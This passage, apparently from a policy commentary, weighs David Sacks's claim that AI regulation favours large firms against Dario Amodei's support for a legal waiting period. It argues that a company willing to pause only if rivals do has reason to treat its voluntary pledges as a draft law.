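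Sacks has a point that large companies can afford audits and paperwork more easily than small ones. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most set back whichever company is ahead. Amodei's position is at least consistent with what Anthropic said when it dropped its promise to pause alone. A company that will hold back only if its rivals do needs a law, because rivals can decline to sign a pledge. It therefore has reason to treat its own voluntary promises as a draft of that law.
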